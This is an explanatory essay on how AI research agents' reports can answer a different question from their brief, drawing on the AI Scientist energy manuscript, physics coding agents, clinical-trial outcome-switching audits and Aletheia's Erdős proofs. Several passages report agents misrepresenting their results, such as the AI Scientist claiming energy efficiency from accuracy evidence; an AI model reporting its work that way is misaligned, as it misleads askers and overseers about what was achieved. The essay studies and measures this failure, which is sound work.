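# Checking whether an AI agent's research report still answers the original question

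## What it means for a report to answer its question, and how a check is scored

An AI research agent is a program built around a language model that takes a person's question, works on it over many steps and returns a written report. Deep-research agents search many sources and write long cited reports, while other agents run code or experiments and write up the results as a paper. An agent's brief is the question and instructions it receives at the start. A report can be fluent, accurate and well sourced and still answer a different question from the one in the brief, often an easier one. Question drift occurs when a report answers a materially different question from the one the asker wanted answered, but the agent presents it as an answer to the original. Researchers have not settled on a name for this failure. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses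 the term "objective drift", and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) lists "instruction drift" among five causes of failure.

In the main case in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, an agent was asked to make neural network training more energy-efficient, which meant reducing compute while holding accuracy steady. The agent wrote a new training schedule and benchmarked both accuracy and compute. Both increased, but in the finished paper the agent still claimed to have improved training efficiency, using accuracy as its main evidence.

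The agent was the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo start-up Sakana.ai announced in 2024. The first-hand account, Beel, Kan and Baumgart's *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025), is milder than the retelling by Rasheed and colleagues. Beel and colleagues ran the system on GPT-4o, now an old model, and asked it for ways to reduce the carbon footprint of recommender systems. The algorithm was a simple recommender running on an ordinary processor, not a neural network. One manuscript claimed its method was energy-efficient because prediction error was lower and training time fell from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use rose. Rasheed and colleagues give 23% more computation and 18% more running time, which does not fit a one-second saving, so those percentages are best ignored. Both accounts fault the paper for offering mostly evidence about accuracy when the brief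 was about energy.

This failing differs from factual error, such as the incorrect or invented numbers that Beel and colleagues also found in four of the seven manuscripts the system produced. It also differs from an unsupported claim, where the cited source does not back the sentence, and from claim drift, where a reported claim does not match the source, code or experiment behind it. The energy manuscript had more than one of these faults, since its data did not support the word "energy-efficient" either. But if an editor had checked and corrected its numbers and changed "more energy-efficient" to "more accurate", every sentence would be true and supported, and the manuscript would still not answer the question about energy.

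*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) scores a report r on factual grounding, G(r, D), consistency across sources, C(r, D), and task completeness, U(r, q), where D is the pool of evidence the agent gathered and q is the question. Only task completeness depends on q, so a grader who sees the report and its sources but not the question can measure the other two but cannot detect drift. The auditing standard that Rasheed and colleagues propose cannot detect it either. It measures whether each claim has a traceable path to a source, whether the source entails the claim, whether the report discloses conflicts in the evidence, and how long an expert needs to verify a claim. In defining a claim, they assume that it answers part of the query.

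*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents make decisions about AI research from papers published before a cutoff date, shows that an answer can have highly traceable evidence and still agree poorly with the reference. One planning answer scored 0.892 out of 1 for the traceability of its evidence but 0.200 for agreement with the reference ranking, because it put last the gap that the reference put first. The team compared answers with reference decisions and found four recurring kinds of drift: the wrong level of specificity, confusion of a cause with a symptom or opportunity, the wrong type of action, and the wrong time horizon. All four were associated with lower agreement with the reference, but their links to traceability were weak or mixed. The association with agreement is partly built in, because the drift and agreement scores both measure distance from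 the same reference. The reference also drew on later papers that the agents never saw, so an agent could "drift" in this sense by giving a poor forecast in response to exactly the question it received. The figures therefore measure something related to question drift but different from it.

### Taking a question apart

It is easier to judge whether a report answers its question by splitting the question into parts and checking the report against each one. Medicine has long done this with PICO, which *Some considerations on target estimands for health technology assessment* sets out as population, intervention, comparator and outcome. For research in general, the intervention may be any object of study, and it helps to add the kind of answer wanted, such as a yes or no, a number, a ranking or an explanation. In the energy case, the report kept the object of study but changed the outcome.

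In some runs of a physics experiment in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026), the object of the question changed. Coding agents were given a simulated light detector embedded in ice and asked whether the distribution of photon arrival times at one detector module can be used to tell muons from electrons. The population is the simulated particle events, the object is arrival times, the comparison is muon against electron, and the outcome is statistical separation. In six of 15 runs, not counting a control group that was given a suitable timing measure with its formula and rationale, the agent settled on the number of photons or a statistical classifier, bypassing the physics of timing. Photon counts may separate the particles well, but they do not show whether arrival times can. Eulig was studying true-looking results defended with false physics and does not describe these six runs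 as question drift. Whether they count as drift depends on how openly each report disclosed the switch.

The strict version of this decomposition is the estimand, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. The official definition, in FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), is "a precise description of the treatment effect reflecting the clinical question". The guidance keeps the estimand apart from the estimator, which is the method of calculation, and from the estimate, which is the number that comes out. It takes five attributes to pin an estimand down:

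- the population;
- the treatments under comparison;
- the outcome variable for each patient;
- the summary measure that compares the groups;
- the handling of "intercurrent events", meaning things that happen after treatment starts and affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist, such as a patient stopping the drug.

*Why estimands are needed to define treatment effects in clinical trials* fills in most of these for diabetes: patients with type 2 diabetes, the change in HbA1c (a blood measure of long-run sugar levels) from the start to week 26, and the difference in means between the groups. People forget the last attribute, which covers events such as patients starting a further medicine halfway through the trial. An analyst can use those patients' blood values regardless, and the result then describes the effect of prescribing the drug when patients can add others. Or the analyst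 can estimate what the values would have been without the extra medicine. Both analyses fit the brief "does the drug lower HbA1c?" and neither contains an error, but their results may well differ.

Human researchers do not always make their question clear either. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, notes concerns that the precise question behind a trial is often unclear. It adds that a proposal to include estimands, which define the effect a trial aims to estimate, in the reporting standard did not reach consensus. *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands* argues for stating them so that readers don't have to infer the question from the methods, perhaps wrongly. Explicit questions help in checking an AI agent's work for the same reason, because the question the report says it answers can be compared directly with the one the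 agent was given. However, estimands suit questions about the size of an effect. A brief that asks for the main objections to a policy has a scope and a wanted kind of answer, but no summary measure.

### Changed questions and badly worded ones

A reformulation is any change the agent makes to the question, such as narrowing it, swapping a measure or altering the population. Some changes are right, for example when the data for one country do not exist or the question rests on a false premise, but the report still needs to tell the asker. One of Eulig's agents proposed a timing measure that fails at long range and limited its claim to detectors less than 20 metres away. This answer is narrower than the question called for, and the reader knows exactly how much narrower. If the agent had presented the measure as a general solution, the same data would have misled the reader. A checker therefore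 asks whether each change had a good reason and whether the report declares it. A change made for a bad reason is still poor work if declared, but the reader knows the question has changed.

Drift is usually towards whatever is easier to establish. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) describe an experiment on whether civil conversation improves people's attitudes to democratic institutions. The researcher randomly assigns participants to a polite chatbot or a rude one. A therapist assigned to the rude chatbot calms it down, while an internet troll trades insults with it, so two people in the same group have quite different conversations, for reasons that may also shape their views of democracy. Randomisation identifies the effect of being assigned to a chatbot, but identifying the effect of the conversation requires further assumptions. The effect of assignment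 is a legitimate quantity and much easier to estimate, but Fresh and Shin do not settle for it merely because it is easier. An agent that reported the effect of assignment under the original title would have drifted from its question.

A brief can also differ from the intended question, which is what the asker wanted to know. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep-research agent and compared the first version of each question with the last. The last version contained information missing from the first in 176 of 203 pairs. Among those 176, the first version lacked scope in 45%, precise terminology in 37% and preferences about the answer in 33%. They then made benchmark questions vaguer in the same ways, for instance by replacing the name of a drug class with "pain relievers", gave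 three agents either the original or the vaguer version, and had a language model grade every answer against the complete question.

Leaving out the scope or blurring the terms was enough to significantly reduce coverage of the complete question for most agents and benchmarks. Citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they accompany, hardly changed. When every part of the question was vague, it rose by 0.45 percentage points for one agent and fell by 2.14 for another, and neither change was significant. The third agent was excluded because it does not cite its sources explicitly. This is about as direct a demonstration as exists that checking citations does not detect a change of question. It does not show that the agents substituted a different question, since they never saw the complete wording and may have faithfully answered the version they were given.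 Similarly, in mathematics, a valid proof can settle a misread version of a problem.

Wen and colleagues also classified how the agents reacted to missing information. The most common reaction was to answer without noticing that anything was missing. Agents that did notice usually stated an assumption and continued, and only occasionally asked. In three of the four conditions, runs with a stated assumption lost more quality than runs without one. This may be because agents state assumptions mainly when a question is badly underspecified, rather than because stating one does harm. Either way, a stated assumption tells the reader which question the agent answered, but doesn't make the agent any more likely to answer the intended one.

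### Four checks, and how to test them

People check finished reports in four ways. In the simplest, comparison with the brief, someone looks for differences, part by part, between the original question and the one the report answers. In expert review, a specialist, ideally the person who posed the question, judges whether the report answers what the asker wanted to know. A language-model judge grades the report, often with a rubric, which is a list of separately graded criteria that a good answer to that particular question should meet. The fourth check requires the agent to declare each change it made to the question.

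Any of these checks can fail, so each needs its own test. The usual test runs the check on reports that experts have already labeled as drifted or sound, and counts how often its results match their labels. In an invented example, a language-model judge checks 200 reports, 40 of which have drifted.

| Invented example | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted | 32 | 8 | 40 |
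| Sound | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 48 | 152 | 200 |

Recall is the share of drifted reports that the judge flags, 32 of 40, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged reports that drifted, 32 of 48, or 67%. A team that reads only the flagged reports can compute precision, but to compute recall it must also read the reports that the judge passed. With only 40 drifted reports, the measured 80% is compatible, by the usual formula, with a true recall anywhere from roughly 65% to 90%.

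Raw agreement is the share of reports on which the judge and the experts give the same verdict. Both flag 32 of the 200 reports and both pass 144, so they agree on 176, or 88%. A judge that never flags anything would score 80% while catching no flawed reports, because it agrees with the experts on all 160 sound ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The judge flags 24% of reports and the experts flag 20%, so if their verdicts were unrelated, both would flag 0.24 × 0.20 = 4.8% of reports and both would pass 0.76 × 0.80 = 60.8%, for a chance agreement of 65.6%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or about 0.65. For a judge that never flags anything, kappa is 0.

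Macro F1 also penalizes a judge that never flags a report. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. It is 0.73 for the class "drifted" and 0.92 for the class "sound". Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, about 0.83, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. The judge that never flags gets 0.44.

These figures depend on how common drift is as well as on the judge. If the judge still catches 80% of drifted reports and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, but only 10 reports in 200 have drifted instead of 40, it flags 8 drifted reports and 19 sound ones. Precision falls from 67% to 30% and kappa from 0.65 to 0.39, while raw agreement rises slightly to 89.5%. A test set with a high proportion of drifted reports will therefore overstate the precision and kappa of a check that has to work where drift is uncommon.

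This scoring treats the experts' labels as the truth, but experts disagree, especially about what counts as a material difference. The energy manuscript, for example, reported a training time, which is a rough proxy for energy. One specialist could fairly call the paper a weak answer to the right question, and another could call it an answer to the wrong one. Suppose, in the invented example, that the labels come from an expert who misses 8 of the 40 drifted reports and wrongly marks 8 sound ones as drifted. A judge that was right about all 200 reports would disagree with the expert 16 times and score 80% on recall, 80% on precision and 0.75 on kappa. A judge that repeated the expert's mistakes would get a perfect score on all three. Once a judge agrees with the expert more often than experts agree with one another, a higher score may mean better judgement or only closer imitation, and the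 test cannot distinguish them. Having several experts label each report and discuss the disputed cases helps, but it costs more.

A study should report how well its experts agreed, and on what. Tian and colleagues give a kappa of 0.821 among three annotators, but the annotators were rating how persuasive an answer was on a seven-point scale, with partial credit for near misses. They might agree much less on whether the answer had drifted. Beel and colleagues tested the AI Scientist's built-in reviewer, which recommended rejecting nine of ten papers by human authors, although human reviewers had accepted five of the ten. They asked whether human judgement, with its known inconsistencies, should be the benchmark at all. The same reviewer also recommended rejecting all seven of the system's own manuscripts, including the energy paper. Counting only accept and reject decisions makes this look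 like a success, but the reviewer's stated reasons, such as the use of a single small dataset, included none of the serious faults that Beel and colleagues had found.

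## Clinical trials: comparing published outcomes with registered ones

The longest-running comparison of finished reports with their original questions comes from medicine. Before a clinical trial starts, its investigators submit the list of outcomes they plan to measure to a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which dates the entry. The primary outcome is the main one the trial is designed to test, and the others are secondary. Once the paper is published, an auditor can check whether it reports the registered outcomes. The outcome is one attribute of the estimand, so a trial that changes its primary outcome answers a different question.

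Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from the ones a trial registered. According to the literature review *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, it includes omitting a registered primary outcome, introducing an unregistered one, swapping a primary outcome with a secondary one, and changing the time of measurement. The danger is that investigators choose the outcome after seeing the results. If a trial tests a useless drug on 14 independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. If the paper presents that outcome as the planned one, readers cannot tell from the paper that the trial tested 13 others.

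### The COMPare audit

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) audited all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. CONSORT, the reporting standard for randomised trials, listed all five as endorsers. It requires a paper to report every pre-specified outcome and to declare and explain any change made after the trial began.

For each trial, a researcher first established what the investigators had planned. The researcher preferred to use a protocol, the full plan of the trial, dated before the trial began, but only 29 trials had a public one. For the rest, the researcher used the last archived version of the registry entry from before the trial began. The researcher copied every planned outcome onto a data sheet, searched the paper and its appendices for each one, and noted any outcome in the paper that was not in the plan.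 A second researcher checked the sheet, and a senior clinician then repeated the extraction. The wording did not have to match, but each time point counted as a separate outcome. Each trial took between one and seven hours.

COMPare measured only undeclared changes. If a paper declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported and did not judge the reason given.

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy. The papers omitted 19 of the 97 planned primary outcomes and reported four others only as secondary outcomes. They also omitted 367 of the 818 planned secondary outcomes, bringing the total omitted to 386. They added 365 new outcomes without declaring them.

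The 87% figure overstates how often the question itself changed. A trial counted if its paper left out even one secondary outcome, and such a paper may still answer its main question. The 13 trials (19%) that left out at least one primary outcome entirely are a closer measure of question drift, though some of these had several primary outcomes and may have reported the others.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials.

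| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 67 | 74 of 97 | 58 | 23 |

Only 18 of the 23 published letters appeared in print, 16 in *The Lancet* and two in *Annals*, and the other five appeared online. *The Lancet* took 150 days on average to publish a letter. The *BMJ* was the only journal to correct its outcome reporting, with a formal correction to one trial's paper.

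### What editors and trialists objected to

The editors of *Annals* complained that registries often contain "outdated, vague or erroneous entries". Goldacre and colleagues replied that they used the registry only where no pre-trial protocol was public, and that none of the five *Annals* trials had one. The audit also needs an old entry, because it records the plan before there were any data. Vague entries are a more serious problem, because an auditor cannot tell whether a vaguely defined outcome has changed. Goldacre and colleagues suggest that the trial's paper should then state that its outcomes were inadequately pre-specified.

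*Annals* also argued, correctly, that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor choices, but CONSORT allows investigators to change them if they declare the change. Some editors thought a discrepancy was harmless if it didn't affect the main results. The team replied that CONSORT makes no such exception. That is correct, but it doesn't show how many of the 756 discrepancies the team counted would have misled anyone. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* cited lack of space, although the average paper in the audit included 5.4 new outcomes without declaring them.

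In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed responses from 20 research teams. One team had published its analysis plan before unblinding the data and considered that early enough, but COMPare insisted on the outcomes fixed before the trial began. Investigators can't pick an outcome for its result before seeing any results, but a change made blind still changes the question, and readers need to know about it. Another team objected to counting time points separately, which had turned repeated measurements of depression and anxiety into 21 unplanned outcomes. COMPare replied that investigators who are free to choose the time point can choose the most favourable one. That justifies checking time points, but the total of 365 added outcomes depends heavily on the rule for counting them.

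Trialists and editors had good reason to look for mistakes in the audit, and the audit team accepted two coding errors among the 756 discrepancies. That suggests high precision, although the team was judging disputes about its own work. Recall is unknown because nobody counted the discrepancies the auditors missed.

Matching published outcomes to registered ones can take a lot of specialist knowledge. For example, editors at the *New England Journal* said that COMPare had overlooked an outcome in an antiviral trial, the patients' response at week four. The paper reported virus levels in the fourth week of treatment, but the planned outcome was the response four weeks after treatment ended. A check for similar wording would probably have treated the two as the same outcome.

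### How often researchers declare their own changes

In the COMPare trials, researchers declared only 13.7% of their new outcomes as new. Psychologists who preregister a study, by publishing a dated plan before seeing the data, do not do much better. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined the articles that *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Of the 38 plans, four had no identifiable final version and seven others had too little detail. For the remaining 27 studies, they compared the plan with the article on the hypothesis, variables, sample size, exclusion criteria, procedure and analysis.

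Two studies followed their plans completely, and one disclosed all its deviations. The other 24 (89%) did not fully disclose their deviations, and nine of these disclosed none of them. Some authors disclosed even small deviations. For example, one team explained why it had tested 81 children instead of the planned 80. The most common undisclosed deviations were in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the exclusion criteria (12 studies). These figures therefore mostly reflect changes of method, although changing the exclusion criteria can also change the population that the research question covers.

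Claesen and colleagues gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, so they probably missed some deviations. They asked the articles' authors to check the coding and then changed 14 of 162 ratings, in some cases because they had misread the plan or overlooked a detail in the article. They and the authors still disagreed about eight ratings, mostly over whether a small difference in sample size counted as a deviation. Even careful readers who have both documents make mistakes, and asking the authors can reveal some of them.

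Larger reviews show that discrepancies are common, but provide less evidence on whether authors declare them. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a 2015 systematic review, covered 27 studies and found that a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled results from thousands of studies, nearly all of them clinical, and estimated that 29% to 37% had a primary-outcome discrepancy and 50% to 75% had a secondary-outcome discrepancy. The 2023 review was meant to estimate undisclosed discrepancies, but 57 of the 89 articles it drew on did not report whether authors had disclosed their changes, so its percentages mix declared and undeclared changes.

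Making the registration easier to consult may not be enough. The 2023 review describes a trial in which sending peer reviewers information about the study's registration did not reduce discrepancies.

### Language models as auditors

The COMPare team had hoped to continue beyond six weeks but stopped because of the workload and the rejected letters. Language models could make such audits much less work, and recent studies have tested them on parts of the task.

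*An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (Ying, Ninan and colleagues, 2026) compared the last registration before each of 150 completed trials began with the trial's latest record on ClinicalTrials.gov, where investigators also post results. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, broke each outcome into elements such as the measuring instrument and any cutoff, paired up outcomes from the two versions, and looked for differences. Their combined answers identified 195 of the 203 dropped outcomes and 422 of the 431 added ones. Among correctly paired outcomes, they detected changes with 97% recall and 95% precision. Running a model cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, depending on the model.

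These results are less impressive than they look, because 689 of the 821 paired outcomes had changed. A program that flagged every pair would have had a recall of 100% and a precision of 84%. Judging from the rounded figures, the models wrongly flagged about a quarter of the 132 unchanged pairs. If only one outcome in ten had changed, the same error rates would give a precision of roughly 30%. Many of the changes were also minor. The most common was that the later record stated whether the outcome was continuous or categorical, which the registration had left out. The human raters also saw one model's output while labelling, which may have biased their labels towards it.

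Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues, in *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, looked only at primary outcomes. On 100 hand-labelled records, GPT-4o achieved an F1 of 0.88 for added outcomes, 0.81 for removed ones and 0.67 for modified ones. It then found changes in 40.7% of 27,227 drug trials. Most of the trials with changes had a modified outcome, which the model detected least accurately, so 40.7% is a rough estimate.

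*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) tested whether small open models could tell if a reported outcome matched the primary one, using 2,496 pairs of outcomes from trial articles. The best combination of three models found matches with a precision of 0.758 and a recall of 0.793. An auditor wants to find mismatches, for which the recalculated precision is about 94% and recall about 93%. These figures are high partly because 79% of the test pairs were mismatches. The models rejected about one in five genuine matches, so they would raise many false alarms on papers that had reported their outcomes faithfully.

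A single annotator labelled the matches after consulting experts, and a specialist could reasonably dispute some of the labels. For example, the annotator accepted "glycaemic control" as a match for "log HbA1c", the blood-sugar measure, but rejected "systolic BP" as a match for "blood pressure". Making the models suitably strict is also hard. They tended to accept outcomes that a paper had reported only in part, so Ajdovec and colleagues told them to require every component. Llama 3 then rejected two thirds of the genuine matches.

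*RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that compares a registration with the journal article, as COMPare did and these three tests did not. The user chooses what to compare, such as sample size or primary outcome, and the software retrieves the relevant passages from both documents. A language model then labels each comparison as a deviation, no deviation or too little information, and the user reads the passages and decides. Cummins and colleagues say the tool often catches deviations that their own team missed, but they had not yet finished a formal evaluation and give no precision or recall.

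### What a brief to an agent lacks

This kind of audit depends on a dated, itemised record of the question. A brief to an AI agent is usually dated and has fixed wording, so the agent cannot quietly rewrite it afterwards. But a one-paragraph brief is rarely itemised. Suppose it asks whether a drug helps older people with high blood pressure, and the report gives the change in systolic pressure after 12 weeks in patients over 60. An auditor cannot say the agent switched the measure, the time point or the age limit, because the brief specified none of them. Omissions are also hard to spot, because COMPare found dropped outcomes by working through a list, which the brief does not provide. The brief also doesn't separate primary from secondary outcomes, which would show which changes matter most, and it has no equivalent of CONSORT to establish which changes the agent must declare.

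Even registries often fall short of this. Ying and colleagues found that only 12.8% of the outcomes they assessed in the original registrations were completely defined. An agent could be told to expand its brief into an itemised plan before starting work, and a checker could then compare the report with the plan. But trial investigators register their own question, while the agent would be writing down its interpretation of someone else's. If it misread the brief, the plan would contain the same mistake and a report that followed the plan would pass, so the asker would need to approve the plan before the work began.

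## The Erdős problems: correct proofs of the wrong statement

An AI agent can answer the wrong question even when its brief seems as clear as a mathematical conjecture. A conjecture is often one sentence long, its terms are defined, and a proof of it either works or doesn't. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an agent called Aletheia on 700 conjectures that a public database listed as open. Mathematicians judged 63 of its solutions correct, but 50 of those (79%) answered a question the problem's author had not meant.

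Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, left many unsolved problems in his papers. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website that collects them, and by January 2026 it listed 1,179. On the site, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none.

### From 700 problems to 13 answers

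*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the run. Aletheia, which uses Google's Gemini Deep Think model, writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and its built-in verifier also checks them in prose. The verifier passed 212 responses as potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded these and set 12 aside as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended. The other 200 fell into three groups.

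| Graders' verdict | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct proof, unintended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct proof, intended question | 13 | 6.5% |
| Total | 200 | 100% |

The mathematicians compared each proof with the problem Erdős intended, so the count of 50 measures question drift directly. Feng and colleagues do not report how often Aletheia stated which reading of a problem it had chosen. The verifier passed all 50, presumably because it used the same wording as the rest of the agent. The mathematicians graded only the answers that the verifier had passed, so nobody knows whether any of Aletheia's answers to the other 488 problems were good.

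The 79% overstates how often Aletheia misread a problem, because it covers only the successful attempts. Most of the 700 problems were too hard for Aletheia, and it was more likely to succeed where a misreading had made the problem easy. The 50 proofs of unintended statements come to 7% of all the problems it attempted, but some of its failed attempts may also have started from a misreading.

### How a correct proof missed the question

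Most of the misreadings came from definitions. Bloom's site explains its conventions for technical terms, but the team had not given these to Aletheia, which often chose a different, equally valid meaning. For example, it confused two kinds of convolution, an operation that combines two sequences. Additive convolution multiplies terms whose positions add up to a given number, while Dirichlet convolution multiplies terms whose positions multiply to that number. A proof about one usually proves nothing about the other. The agents that Wen and colleagues studied also mostly overlooked such gaps.

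In other cases the written problem was wrong because someone had copied it incorrectly or left out a condition, either on the website or in Erdős's own papers, and this made the problem too easy. Many, but not all, of the 50 proofs were trivial for this kind of reason. Feng and colleagues do not give a count for each cause.

It was sometimes unclear whether a proof answered the intended question. In problem 654, Erdős asked whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, at least one must have close to n different distances to the others. Aletheia answered no. It placed the points on two perpendicular lines, at powers of 2 from the crossing on one line and powers of 3 on the other, and showed that every point has fewer than three quarters of n different distances. This fully answers the question as worded on the website. But elsewhere Erdős also required that no three points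 lie on a line, which rules out Aletheia's construction. Aletheia tried to answer that version too, but got it wrong. Feng and colleagues included the problem among the 13 as a partial solution, though a stricter grader might have put it with the 50.

### Checking the question took longer than checking the proof

The first human graders were mathematicians who mostly did not specialise in the relevant areas. They worked quickly, and may have made some wrong decisions as a result, and narrowed the list to 27 candidates. The team's domain experts studied these carefully and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new. The team then circulated the remaining solutions privately among further experts.

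Since 63 proofs were correct and only 27 candidates remained, the non-specialists must have rejected at least 36 correct proofs of unintended statements. So non-specialists could spot most of the misreadings. The quick first pass may also have discarded some good answers, in which case 13 is too low. Feng and colleagues do not report how well the graders agreed with one another.

The remaining cases were much harder. Feng and colleagues write that the longest and most arduous step was checking whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. The count was substantially higher than 13 before this step, and the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five. They attribute the later losses to the literature, not to errors in the proofs.

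An expert needs only a proof and the results it cites to check the proof, but may need several of Erdős's papers to check what he meant, because he often posed a problem more than once and in different words. Searching the literature is also open-ended, because an earlier solution may not mention the problem. The answer to problem 1089 was a passing remark in a 1981 paper, apparently written without knowing that Erdős had asked the question. The answer to problem 333 followed from a theorem that Erdős had published with a co-author before he posed the problem.

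Eight of the 13 answers were already in the literature. Aletheia had found five of these there and had apparently worked out the other three itself. The remaining five answers seemed new, although three settled only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues' experts thought that none of these five would make a research paper on its own. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) counts four problems that Aletheia solved by itself.

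The team was grading its employer's agent, so it had an interest in a good result. But on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao, it published the failures along with the successes, which makes the low figure of 13 easier to believe. Graders can also distinguish a wrong proof from one that answers the wrong question much more clearly in mathematics than experts can make the same distinction in open-ended empirical work.

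### Erdős-75: an accurate copy of a flawed question

Problem 75 is about infinite graphs. A graph is a set of points, some joined in pairs. Its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give joined points different colours, and an independent set is a set of points with no two joined. Erdős asked whether a graph could need ℵ₁ colours (the smallest uncountable infinity) even though its finite pieces are easy to colour. Here "easy" means that, for every ε above 0, every sufficiently large finite piece with n points contains an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) points.

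Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem provides graphs that need ℵ₁ colours but whose finite pieces need many colours only if they are very large. Aletheia chose a graph in which any piece that needs k colours, for k of 3 or more, has at least 2^(2^(k−3)) points. A piece with n points then needs at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours. The points with the most common colour form an independent set of at least n / (log₂ log₂ n + 3) points. Because the double logarithm grows so slowly, this exceeds n^(1−ε) once n is large enough.

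The proof is correct, and the website had copied the problem accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. But outside experts told the team that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper. He had stated it correctly in a 1982 paper with two co-authors and in another 1995 paper. A checker who compared the proof with the website's statement, and that statement with its source, would have found nothing wrong.

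Feng and colleagues explain the missing condition for a stronger version of the problem, in which the independent set must contain a fixed fraction of the n points. The graph must need ℵ₁ colours and must also have only ℵ₁ points. Another of Google DeepMind's internal models had proved the stronger version without this condition, except for one invalid step, which the team repaired with an extra assumption. The graph in that proof has more than ℵ₁ points, so the proof does not settle the corrected problem.

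### Erdős-728: what a proof checked in Lean certifies

Some researchers write proofs in Lean instead of prose. Lean is a formal language in which definitions, statements and proofs are all computer code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows by fixed rules. If the kernel accepts a proof, errors in the reasoning are very unlikely, but a person still has to write the statement in Lean and may write the wrong one.

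Problem 728 shows how this can happen. Erdős and his co-authors asked how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes an open collection of research problems written in Lean, reproduces an early encoding of the question. The encoding required that, for any positive ε and C, there exist whole numbers a, b and n that meet the divisibility condition, with a and b larger than εn and the gap larger than C log n.

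This is trivial. Let a and b both equal n. Both products are then n! × n!, so one divides the other. The gap is n, which exceeds any fixed multiple of log n once n is large enough. This works for every ε below 1. For larger ε, n = 1 and two consecutive whole numbers for a and b are enough. The kernel would correctly accept such a proof, because the encoded statement is true.

The published problem omitted an upper bound on the gap. The corrected encoding restricts ε to small values and requires the gap to lie between C log n and C′ log n, for any C′ larger than C. Setting a and b equal to n now fails for large n, because the gap is then n, which grows faster than any multiple of log n.

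*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how the problem was solved. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, based on an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The website's wording of the problem was vague at the time, and it was unclear whether Barreto's version was the one Erdős intended. Participants in the website's forum decided that the proof was only a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had agreed on. The reply was yes, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof of that version.

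Lean could not have shown that the earlier proof was only a partial answer; the forum participants had to work that out from the mathematics and from what Erdős was likely to have meant. The later proof establishes that for any C₁ smaller than C₂, and any ε below ½, infinitely many choices of a, b and n satisfy the divisibility condition with a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. Both a and b lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, which excludes the trivial solution. Tao then observed that the same argument allows much larger gaps, up to about e^(c√(log n)) for some small constant c, so the agreed version was not the best possible answer to "how large?" either.

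Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), including Tao, treat these as separate checks in their survey *From Solvers to Research*. The kernel determines whether a proof is acceptable under the stated rules and definitions, but a separate review has to determine whether the formal statement keeps the meaning of the original. They warn that a translation can compile, and even be proved, yet mean something different from its source.

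Translation into Lean also introduces mistakes. *Formal Conjectures* reports fixing 291 unfaithful statements and traces 252 of them (87%) to the translation. In one case, the code defined a polynomial with only odd coefficients by requiring every coefficient to be odd. But Lean also counts the zero coefficients beyond a polynomial's highest power, and zero is even, so no polynomial could meet the definition. Of the 291, *Formal Conjectures* classifies only Erdős-728 as a mathematical error in the source.

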